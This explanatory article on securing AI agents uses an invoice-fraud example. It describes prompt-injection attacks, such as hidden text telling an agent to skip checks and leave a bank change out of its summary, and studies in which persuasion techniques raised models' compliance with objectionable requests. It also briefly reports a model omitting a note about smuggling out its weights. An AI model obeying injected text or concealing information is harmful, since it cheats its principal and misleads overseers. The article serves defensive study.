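# Manipulation Resistance, Verifiable Intentions and Human Confirmation in AI Agents

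## The three goals and the agents they concern

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a task. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that takes in and produces text, and use software tools to send email, move money, edit files and change databases. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Since a wrong action usually does more harm than a wrong answer, researchers want agents to have three properties. Outsiders should be unable to turn an agent against its principal, somebody should be able to check what the agent is trying to achieve, and a human should confirm any irreversible or ruinous act before it happens.

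Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its mailbox, accounting records and bank account, and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices as they fall due. An email arrives in the name of a supplier the firm has used for years. According to the email, the supplier has changed banks, and future payments should go to a new account. An invoice for £4,800 is due that day. The agent changes the account number in the records and pays. Two weeks later, the real supplier calls to say it hasn't been paid.

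A thief deceived the agent with a false notice that the supplier had changed banks. Suppliers do change banks, and a genuine notice would have looked much the same. The bank statement doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. The agent may have been trying to pay the supplier and been wrong about where the supplier banks, or it may have been trying to empty the list of unpaid invoices and would have paid any account that let it tick off the item. Nobody asked the owner to approve the payment. If asked, she might well have phoned the supplier first.

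The three goals address separate problems. A well-meaning agent can be deceived, and an agent can pursue the wrong aim without anyone having deceived it. In either case, a person may or may not have had the chance to stop it.

### How a language-model agent works

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a machine-learning model together with whatever gives it basic functions, such as a memory and scaffolding (the ordinary software that runs the model and connects it to tools). According to the paper, an agent differs from a chatbot because it deals directly with the world as well as with its user, and from a conventional program because it can adapt to an under-specified instruction. For example, "Pay invoices as they fall due" leaves open what to do about a changed account number.

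The agent works in a loop:

1. **Instructions.** The developer writes standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The principal adds the task.
2. **Context.** The scaffolding joins these, and everything that has happened so far, into one long text. This text is the context, and apart from what the model learned in training it is all the model has to go on.
3. **Model.** The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), selects one, appends it, and repeats.
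4. **Tool call.** If the output has an agreed format, the scaffolding treats it as a request that some software do something, such as open the newest email or pay £4,800 to a given account. The model itself moves no money. It produces text that requests a payment.
5. **Result.** The software carries out the request and returns some output, for instance the body of the email, which the scaffolding adds to the context.
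6. **Next step.** The model runs again on the longer context, until it produces a final answer or the scaffolding reaches a limit on time or steps.

In the invoice case, the agent goes through the loop at least four times, to read the email, look up the invoice, change the supplier's record and pay. Between the agent's request for a payment and the payment itself, ordinary software can refuse the request or hold it for a person, which is very important for confirmation. The risk of manipulation arises one step later, when the results come back, because they often contain text written by strangers.

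| Text in the invoice agent's context | Who wrote it |
| --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | The developer |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or the company that supplies the tool |
| "Pay invoices as they fall due" | The principal |
| Email about the new bank account | Anyone who knows the firm's address |
| Attached invoice | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| Entry from the accounting records | The firm, though it may have copied parts from old invoices |
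| The agent's earlier notes and requests | The model, after reading all of the above |

Untrusted content is anything the principal neither wrote nor vouched for. The label describes where the text came from, and most untrusted content is honest. The last two rows show why the boundary is hard to keep. Once the agent has summarised a stranger's email in its notes, the stranger's claim appears there in the agent's own words.

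The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which is its only input. Developers insert markers to show where the principal's message ends and the email begins, and they train models to give the principal's words more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency, which can fail. With a database, by contrast, a careful programmer can send the command and the customer's data separately, so text typed into the name field never runs as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, and adding a complete one would be hard without losing what makes the agent useful. The invoice agent, for example, cannot get the amount and due date from the invoice without being influenced by it.

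The thief can therefore lie about the supplier's bank, as he might to a human bookkeeper. He can also write something meant only for the model, such as white text on a white background telling it to skip its usual checks and leave the change out of its weekly summary. A prompt injection is text placed in untrusted content to make a model do something its principal did not ask for.

### The three goals as properties of a system

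The claim that an agent is safe from manipulation is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies a list of actions and a list of sources. An agent is *manipulation-resistant* for those actions and sources if no third party who writes in the sources can manipulate it into taking one of the actions. Manipulating an agent means influencing its choices against its principal's interests through something other than good reasons.

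Noninterference is a stricter property whose definition does not mention manipulation. Let P(t, u) be the account to which the agent sends a given supplier's money, where t is the trusted text and u the untrusted content. Noninterference for the payee's account means that P(t, u) = P(t, u′) for every pair u and u′, so no email can change where the money goes. The thief's email then fails, but so does a genuine notice from the supplier. The firm would need another way to make real changes, such as having the owner edit the supplier list after a phone call. Nobody would want noninterference for all of an agent's actions, because its email could then have no effect on what it does.

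An agent has *verifiable intentions* if somebody can check what it intends without relying on the agent's own word. An agent's intention is the outcome it acts to bring about, as distinct from side effects it merely foresees. An agent could therefore intend exactly what its principal would wish and still lack the property if nobody can verify this.

Whether an agent always has an intention to check is less clear than whether there is something to check for the other two goals. Casper and Mindermann (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, current frontier systems have. Research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do and want what people intend, therefore concentrates in practice on behaviour. The invoice agent may have no settled aim that distinguishes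 "pay the supplier" from "empty the list", in which case a correct check would have to show that.

*Human confirmation* is a property of the whole system, model and scaffolding together. A system has it for a given list of irreversible or ruinous actions if none of them runs until a human has approved that specific action. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state in time and with acceptable effort and expense. It is ruinous if the loss leaves no chance to recover or learn. The owner's original instruction to pay invoices does not count as confirmation, because she gave it before she had seen this payment. If the payment software holds every transfer to a new account until the owner approves it, the firm has confirmation for those transfers even if the model never asks for it.

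### How the goals depend on one another

Suppose the firm installs such a hold, and the agent writes the request that the owner sees. If the thief's text has influenced the agent, the request may read "Invoice due today, regular supplier, £4,800" and omit the new account. The owner approves it on her phone between meetings. She has confirmed the payment, but this gives little protection, because the thief in effect wrote part of the request. Casper and Mindermann report that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit people's readiness to trust a machine, and others that wear the approver down with too many requests.

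Knowing an agent's intentions would reduce the number of confirmation requests. If the owner knew that the agent was trying to get suppliers paid and would not cut corners to clear its list, she could stop confirming the payments she now checks only for that reason. She would still need to confirm payments to new accounts, because an agent with good intentions can be deceived. Her knowledge might also go out of date. If a hostile email can change what the agent is pursuing, checking its intentions on Monday tells her little about its intentions on Tuesday, so she can rely on verified intentions only if the agent also has some manipulation resistance.

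For now, developers relax confirmation on different grounds. Casper and Mindermann write that approval requirements can loosen as an agent demonstrates reliability. But a record of reliability predicts future behaviour only to the extent that future conditions resemble past ones, and an attacker will try to make them differ.

### How research bodies state the goals

The Singapore document came out of a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including companies that build frontier models and government safety institutes. It states two of the three goals fairly directly. Its priorities for agents in the economy include defences against prompt injection and the hijacking that results. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including adversarial resilience, the capacity to "withstand, detect, and recover from" attacks. This standard is more lenient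 than manipulation resistance as defined above, because an agent that fell for the email but noticed an hour later and got the money back would have shown some resilience.

The companion report recommends requiring human confirmation before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It does not recommend confirmation for every action, which the report describes as impossible once agents carry out long chains of steps.

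None of the ten principles is about intentions. The closest is legibility, the capacity to present an agent's planning and choice of tools in terms people can understand. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge the omission, saying that the companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work exactly as engineered and pursue the wrong goals effectively.

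*Scaling Trust* (2026), from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, sets out a programme for agents that negotiate and trade with other people's agents. It divides the problem into alignment with the user's preferences, intelligence, and coordination with others. ARIA addresses only coordination, betting that it can be improved even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. For manipulation resistance, ARIA wants formal definitions of the attacks and provable defences against prompt injection, whereas the field now mostly relies on red teaming, the practice of hiring or inviting people to attack a system to see which attacks succeed.

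The programme has substitutes for verified intentions that concern an agent's conduct. One is the credible commitment, in which an agent binds itself to a future course of action in a way others can verify. Another is a report that condenses the record of an agent's actions into a short statement its user can inspect. Either would help the owner establish that the agent paid account X on the basis of email Y, but not why it didn't phone the supplier.

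Human confirmation is not among ARIA's aims, and one of its criteria for success is that people should be able to use the tools for major interactions without "regular human intervention". This conflicts with requiring people to confirm routine acts. It may not conflict with requiring them to confirm dangerous ones, if those turn out to be rare enough.

Chan and colleagues mostly propose systems outside the agent. They compare training a model to training a driver, and these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras. Some of the systems need wide adoption. For example, an identity number for an agent is useless until other parties recognise it. But they argue that oversight layers, which let a person intervene in an agent's actions, and rollbacks, which help undo them, are useful immediately, even if only one party adopts them. The invoice firm could put a hold on transfers to new accounts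 without its suppliers changing anything.

### Guarantees, measured rates and promises

There are very different ways to support a claim that an agent has one of these properties, and the meaning of "the agent will not pay a fraudster" depends on the kind of support behind it.

A *guarantee* covers every case in a stated class, under stated assumptions, and comes with an argument that others can check. If the payment software accepts only account numbers from a list that only the owner can edit, no email can add an account to the list, however cleverly it is written. This guarantee depends on the assumptions that the software has no relevant bug, the agent cannot use the owner's password, and the owner does not copy account numbers from emails into the list herself.

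A *measured rate* comes from trials. For manipulation, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the harmful action (or the share of tested scenarios in which the attacker gets it within a stated number of attempts). Suppose a tester sends the invoice agent 300 fraudulent emails and it makes no payment in response. If the trials are independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3/300, or 1%, for the true rate. If the true rate were 1%, a thief who sent 100 such emails would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

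Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that the thief draws his emails from the same pool as the tester. Real attackers look for whatever the tester missed. Casper and Mindermann cite American government work on agent hijacking, which found that defences robust against previously tested attacks can remain vulnerable to new ones. They also cite a public competition that identified more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 production systems. Successful attacks are therefore plentiful, but their rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. Measurements of good conduct are also less reliable because models can now often detect that they are being tested.

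A developer can also easily get a low attack success rate by building an agent that never pays anyone. ARIA therefore plans to score agents in its public competitions on both how well they complete the task and how well they follow their security policy while rival teams try to make them break it.

A *promise* is a statement about future conduct that has no checkable argument or trials to support it. An assurance that an agent pays only genuine suppliers is a promise, whether it comes from the vendor or the agent itself. Promises can be sincere and true. In ARIA's example, a borrower shares her financial history with a lender. Today she has to trust the lender to delete it, but a cryptographic proof of deletion would let her know that it was gone.

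Current guarantees mainly cover the software around the model. According to Casper and Mindermann, current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems themselves behave, although researchers are working on proofs about scaffolding and containment. Guarantees about the surrounding software are reasonably promising for confirmation, and for noninterference over a short list of actions, because ordinary software can enforce both. They are much less useful for verifying intentions, which, if they exist, are in the model.

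A guarantee holds only for the property it covers. Casper and Mindermann distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. The firm with the fixed list of accounts has a guarantee about where its money goes. If a dishonest employee at a listed supplier sends an invoice for goods that never arrived, the agent may still pay it, and the payment would satisfy the guarantee.

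## What it means to manipulate an agent

The thief's email gave the invoice agent a reason to change the account number. If the supplier had really changed banks, that reason would have been a good one, and the owner would have wanted the agent to act on it. So if manipulation is influence through something other than good reasons, whether an agent has been manipulated depends on what counts as a good reason, and on whether a language model responds to reasons at all. Philosophers who write about manipulation nearly always assume the victim is human, and only some of what they say applies to AI agents.

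### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Todd's *Manipulation* (2013) treats manipulation as a way of influencing behaviour that is distinct from both rational persuasion and coercion. Many forms of influence fall between those two, and the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most attempts to describe them into three families.

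On *bypassing* accounts, a manipulator gets around the victim's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine). Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the victim isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But some manipulation is open, as when a teenager nags for a new phone. Counting all non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, since it would include graphic anti-smoking pictures and dressing up for an interview. Moti Gorin more carefully defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses anyone's reasoning.

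On *trickery* accounts, the manipulator gets the victim to adopt something faulty. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. These accounts fit Iago well, but not nagging or peer pressure, which need not make the victim adopt anything faulty.

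*Pressure* accounts address such cases. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who is unconvinced about a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Most defenders of this approach claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow combined the approaches, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define it.

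Of these accounts, trickery best fits a system that may have no beliefs, emotions or settled aims. Whether or not the invoice agent "believed" that the supplier had changed banks, it wrote a false account number in the supplier's record, and the payment followed from that. Trickery also covers some bare commands. Hidden text telling the agent to skip its checks makes no false statement about the world, but when it works, it does so by passing for an instruction from someone entitled to give one.

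Defining manipulation as hidden influence doesn't fit AI agents well, because white text on a white background is hidden from the owner but reaches the model as ordinary tokens. Pressure in the literal sense doesn't apply, since the agent has no job or friendship to lose. A threat might still change the model's output, though, and Rudinow's "weakness" doesn't require feelings. It could be a disposition to respond to something that ought to make no difference.

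One could also define manipulation by the manipulator's psychology rather than the agent's. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses definitions of this kind. The thief certainly has settled intentions, but the agent sees only the email, and a true notice could have the same wording. Intentions are also hard to identify if the attacker is a program that tries out messages and keeps whatever works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about algorithms that learn to steer a website's users without anyone planning it.

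Gorin's idea is probably the most useful for agents, because researchers can test for it without determining what a model thinks. They can give the model two messages that contain the same reasons for a request but differ in some irrelevant way. If the model complies more often with one, something other than the reasons caused the difference.

### Human persuasion techniques tried on models

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly this experiment. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for things it should refuse, such as insulting the user. Some requests used one of the seven principles of persuasion from a well-known book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was on the team. The model complied with 72.1% of these requests and 33.4% of the control requests.

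The team now calls that study preliminary. A larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before they answer, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts asked for help making a regulated drug. After a pilot, the researchers drew six substances from those for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For each persuasion principle, they paired a prompt that used it with a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of 3 models, 6 substances, 7 principles and 2 prompts, or 126,000 in total. Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the prompts that used a principle.

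| Principle | What people tend to do | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Defer to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Stay consistent with what they have already done | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Help those they like | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Return favours | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Value what is about to run out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Follow what others do | 57% | 76% |
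| Unity | Favour their own group | 23% | 45% |

Compliance increased in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the principles, because the results depend heavily on how each prompt words them. The control rates are also a poor measure of how often these models refuse in general, since the team chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused.

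The increase of 16 percentage points is well below the 39 points of 2025. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, reports that newer models appear harder to sway. The request also changed, which may explain some of the difference, since insulting a user who asks for it is less serious than explaining how to make a drug.

Some of the 16 points may be due to good reasons. If many people ask a question, that is weak evidence that the question is ordinary, and a sensible person might give this some weight. Flattery is harder to excuse because it is evidence of very little. It raised compliance from 19% to 26%, even though the models sometimes identified it in their written reasoning.

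Models do not simply share human weaknesses. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a technique outside Cialdini's seven principles, in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for less. In the original field experiment on people, published in 1975, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a class of institutions. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing a larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Of the three models that had yielded to all seven principles, Haiku 4.5 complied less often and the other two showed no statistically significant change.

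Neither later study independently repeats the 2025 experiment, since the same team ran the larger one and Jordan tested a different technique on one narrow family of questions. In all these experiments, the user tries to persuade the model to break the developer's rules, whereas the invoice agent has to resist a third party on its user's behalf. Wording that sways a model in a chat would probably have some effect in an email too, but these figures don't show how large that effect would be.

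### Persuasion, coercion, intrusion and error

Someone can redirect a payment without manipulation. If the real supplier writes that it has changed banks and the firm confirms this by calling a number it already has, the supplier has persuaded the firm with good evidence.

Someone who encrypts the firm's records and demands £4,800 to release them is coercing the owner, even if the agent reads the demand. Kligman and Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draw the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. An agent that pays may be doing what the owner would do.

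A thief who steals the owner's password and edits the supplier list has broken into the software without influencing anyone's choice. The agent then pays the listed account, as it should, and better judgement about emails wouldn't help. But a single attack can both influence an agent's choice and exploit the software's rules. Rudinow describes a man who pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal to get into a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The invoice agent can be in the officer's position if it is deceived into editing the supplier list. The payment software is then in the psychiatrist's position, because its rules require it to pay whatever account is on the list.

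In an honest error, such as when a clerk mistypes a digit or the model misreads one, nobody is trying to steer the agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) notes that models misinterpret their users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. The boundary between error and manipulation is blurry. For example, a supplier might print "final notice" on every first invoice because it gets paid sooner that way. Marcia Baron holds that aiming to get one's way while being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation, so on her view this supplier manipulates both bookkeepers and agents.

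For agents, the definition also requires that the influence go against the principal's interests. Ordinary usage does not require this, since people can manipulate a friend for the friend's own good. The added requirement makes sense if the agent has no interests of its own. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. Her claim is contested when the victim is a person, but it fits the invoice case well, because the thief wrongs the owner by stealing from her.

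### The confused deputy

Computer scientists faced a related problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler (a program that translates other programs) at a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file in which the compiler would write debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file for his output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

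Nobody had lied to the compiler, and the code that wrote the output had been correct when written. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the user and the company but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which he didn't have.

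A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with less privilege tricks into misusing its authority. The thief can't make payments from the firm's account, so he gets the agent to make one. Under a capability system, his email could still mention an account number, but that would not grant permission to pay the account.

Social engineering is the corresponding trick on people, in which a con artist who lacks access deceives an employee who has it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model with malicious instructions. However, the thief's notice about the bank account need not contain any instructions. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the term "data injection" for attacks that rely on malicious data alone. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution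 Integrity* (2026) likewise separates attribution confusion, where the agent mistakes a stranger's text for its user's command, from judgement manipulation, where it treats the text as data but is still misled by it. A model that never obeyed a stranger's instructions could still pay the thief because it had concluded that this was how to pay the supplier.

### Noninterference and sound judgement

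One way to resist manipulation is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in 1982, and researchers have used it both for keeping secrets in and for keeping bad influences out. The condition extends from a single account number to any list of protected actions. Let A(t, u, r) be the protected actions the agent takes, in order and with all their details, where t and u are the trusted text and the untrusted content, as before, and r stands for the random choices the model makes in selecting tokens. The agent has noninterference for those actions if

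A(t, u, r) = A(t, u′, r) for all t, r, u and u′.

Labelling the email as untrusted does not guarantee that its text, u, has no effect on protected actions. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that the model still computes its next token from trusted and untrusted text together. If the model chooses a protected action after reading u, a different u may lead to a different choice.

The equation also rules out acting on a genuine notice, not just the thief's, and a more intelligent model would not change this. How much this matters depends on the action. If the firm has forty suppliers and two of them change banks each year, the owner has to make two phone calls and edit the list twice, which seems a small burden for the protection. But amounts come from the invoices and change every month, and an owner who had to type in each one would have little use for the agent.

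Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer would complete it whatever the data are. "Archive my newest email" is one example. "Pay the invoices that fall due" is data dependent, because different invoices require different payments.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a weaker standard than noninterference, which useful agents violate by design. It compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model reads untrusted content without ever obeying it. The comparison uses an ordered record of each run's trusted inputs and effects. An agent has *relative integrity* if, whenever two of its runs have the same trusted inputs but different records, the reference agent could have produced each record, perhaps after reading different untrusted content.

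Dongol's example happens to be an invoice. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys whatever it finds there:

- An ordinary invoice passes, since the reference agent makes the same payment.
- An invoice with an added instruction to change the payee to Mallory also passes. The attacker could have written Mallory in the payee field, and the reference agent would have paid her.
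- An invoice with an instruction to pay Mallory an extra £1,000 fails, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.
- An invoice with an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards fails too, because the reference agent never deletes anything for this task.

The order of events also matters. If an attacker delays a payment until after the user has cancelled it, the inputs and effects are the same as in an honest run, but a reference agent that respects cancellations could not have made the payment after the cancellation.

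A companion paper, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), applies the same approach to leaks. An assistant whose job is to send its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting violates noninterference every time it does so. Relative security permits this, but does not permit an injection that makes the assistant include a private reset code, which it would not have revealed in response to any genuine meeting request. The theory covers only agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. An agent that chooses each tool call as it goes, as the invoice agent does, has no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

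Relative integrity therefore rules out many attacks, but it still allows the theft of £4,800 through the invoice with the changed payee. To stop that theft without blocking genuine notices, the agent needs *sound judgement*, which means giving a stranger's information as much weight as the evidence for it deserves.

Suppose phoning the supplier costs the firm £5 of someone's time. Skipping the call then makes sense only if the chance of fraud is below 5/4,800, or about one in a thousand. The email alone can hardly bring the chance that low. A thief can copy the supplier's letterhead, tone and invoice numbers, so these are about as likely to appear in a false notice as in a true one and should barely change the probability of fraud. An agent with sound judgement would therefore get somebody to phone, and would accept the new account if the supplier confirmed it.

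Judgement can extend to decisions that nobody listed in advance, which noninterference can't, but the best evidence currently available for a model's judgement is a measured rate. Even an agent that judged the evidence correctly may be deceived if the thief has also taken over the supplier's phone line.

### Whether injection can ever be fully prevented

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. His argument goes roughly as follows:

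1. Developers can properly fix SQL injection because a database can enforce a separation between instructions and data.
2. A language model has no such separation. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far.
3. Detecting attacks, marking data as data and training models to prefer real instructions all lay the distinction over a technology that doesn't inherently make it.
4. So it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection in the way that developers can eliminate SQL injection.
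5. Designers should therefore treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

The second premise is a fair description of current models. The step to the fourth is weaker, and David C hedges it accordingly. Without a built-in separation, nothing guarantees that a model will separate commands from other text, but it might still learn to do so very reliably. People have no separate channel for commands either, and most can read a letter containing an order without carrying it out.

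One reply is that engineers can build the separation around the model. In the dual-LLM pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attributes to the programmer Simon Willison, one model plans and makes tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly, while a second model reads the data and can only return values. Costa and colleagues label data and have ordinary software block consequential actions that untrusted data has influenced, unless a policy allows them. This reply is consistent with the NCSC argument. It accepts that the model is confusable and puts the guarantee in the system around it, and David C recommends safeguards of the same general kind.

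Such a guarantee also doesn't ensure that the returned values are true. The reading model may extract the account number from the thief's email flawlessly and return the thief's account. Restricting the model to a yes or a no limits how much a stranger can convey, but a false "yes" to "Is this notice genuine?" is enough to lose £4,800.

The other reply is that training can make failures rare. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the attacks it sees on ChatGPT mostly try to extract private information, and that most of those it knows of fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human would. This is some evidence that training helps, but OpenAI gives no overall failure rate, and the cases it knows of may leave out attacks that nobody noticed. It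 also describes an attack from 2025 that worked 50% of the time in testing with one user request. Even if failures are rare, that is compatible with the NCSC's conclusion, which is about whether they can be eliminated.

OpenAI is pessimistic about one popular defence, a filter that inspects incoming text and tries to block attacks. Early injections were often blunt commands, but the most effective ones now resemble ordinary social engineering, with a plausible business context. Recognising them becomes the same problem as recognising a lie, often without the information needed to do so. In the invoice case, a true notice and a false one can be identical word for word, so a filter that checks only the text must either block both or let both through.

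This would remain true even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data. The NCSC's argument is about mistaking data for commands, while OpenAI's also applies to data that the model correctly treats as data but wrongly believes. But OpenAI's argument is much weaker when no true message could justify the action. An agent can refuse a supplier's request to delete the owner's email without working out whether the supplier is lying, because suppliers have no authority over that email.

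For the rest, OpenAI borrows from how companies have long managed their own staff. A customer-service worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so the company caps the refunds. The invoice firm could likewise limit how much the agent can send to an account it has never paid before, and set that limit in the payment software, where an email to the agent can't change it.

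## How agents are made harder to manipulate

Most defences against manipulation either change the model so that fewer attacks influence it or limit what the agent can do once an attack has worked. For example, better training makes an agent less likely to believe a thief, and a cap on payments protects the firm even if the agent does believe him. Developers usually combine the two approaches. Training and filtering can only lower the measured rate of successful attacks, whereas a limit in ordinary software can provide a guarantee for the actions it covers.

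### Training the model to resist

A language model's basic design does not rank any part of its context above another. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. The paper proposes giving instructions different privileges, as operating systems normally do with programs, so that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the more privileged source.

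The model has to learn this ranking from examples. For an invoice agent, a developer might write an example that combines a standing instruction to check every invoice against the order, a request from the owner to pay the bills, and an email that tells the model to skip the check. The correct output is what the model would have produced if the email had not included that instruction. The developer generates many such conflicts in varied wording and trains the model on the correct outputs. If this goes well, the model learns the ranking and not just a list of suspicious phrases.

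The 2024 work used three levels of privilege. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, which makes ten pairs of levels that can conflict. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable. The gravity weighting penalises serious violations more heavily. For instance, the penalty is larger when a tool's output overrides the platform's safety rules than for a lapse further down the hierarchy.

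The ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, however well a model learns it. It doesn't help with the thief's notice, which doesn't have to contain any instruction.

Adversarial training depends less on the form of the attack. The developer attacks the model during training and rewards it for resisting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they look authoritative or urgent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI automated the attacks by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, a method in which a system improves by competing against other models or copies of itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra, the company's current flagship, against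 GPT-Red while trying to preserve Astra's ability to do legitimate work.

In mathematical terms, let θ be the model's parameters, a an attack, and L(θ, a) the harm that results when the model meets the attack. The developer would like to find

min over θ of max over a of L(θ, a),

which is the model whose worst case is least bad. (The full objective also needs a penalty for failing ordinary tasks.) Nobody can compute the maximum over all possible texts, so GPT-Red or a human supplies the worst attack they can find. The model then becomes robust to attacks like those, and perhaps to others.

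Such training can have odd side effects. In simulated tests of early versions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found two isolated cases in which the model lied by omission. In one, it failed to mention a fictional note it had found, in which an earlier copy of the model explained how to smuggle out the model's weights. Anthropic thinks the best explanation is its work against prompt injection, which presumably taught the model to disregard such text too thoroughly. An invoice agent that behaved the same way might ignore the thief's email without telling the owner that someone had tried to rob her.

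### Screening what the model reads

Developers also use classifiers, separate models that inspect incoming content for signs of an attack. Classifiers don't change the agent's own model, but like training, they rely on having learned to recognise attacks. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the context for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier flags something, the system adjusts the model's behaviour.

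How much this helps depends on the classifier. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With no safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. With the improved safeguards, the smaller Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 2.4%, well below the rate for Opus 4.5 without them.

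OpenAI's objection to such filters, that the best attacks now look like ordinary business messages, still applies.

Microsoft uses both families of defence. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has a detector called Prompt Shields and a technique called spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text from the rest of the context. Microsoft also developed FIDES, the information-flow system of Costa and colleagues, which can block an attack without recognising it.

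### Tracing the path from a stranger to a payment

Designers usually decide what to limit through *source-sink analysis*, a technique from conventional software security. A source is a point where untrusted content enters the system. A sink is an action that could do harm if an attacker influenced it. An attack needs a path from a source to a sink, so designers list both, trace the paths between them, and remove or guard the paths they can't accept. OpenAI has described using this analysis for ChatGPT. Anthropic similarly warns that injection is especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Together, these abilities let an attacker send the data out.

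For the invoice agent, the main source is the mailbox, and an analysis of the sinks might look like this:

| Action the agent can take | What it needs from outside text | Possible restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay an invoice | Amount, due date, supplier's name | Pay only accounts on the supplier list, up to a limit |
| Change a supplier's account number | The new number | Take this action away from the agent |
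| Reply to a supplier | The supplier's question | Write only to addresses already on file |
| Delete an email | Nothing | Take this action away from the agent |

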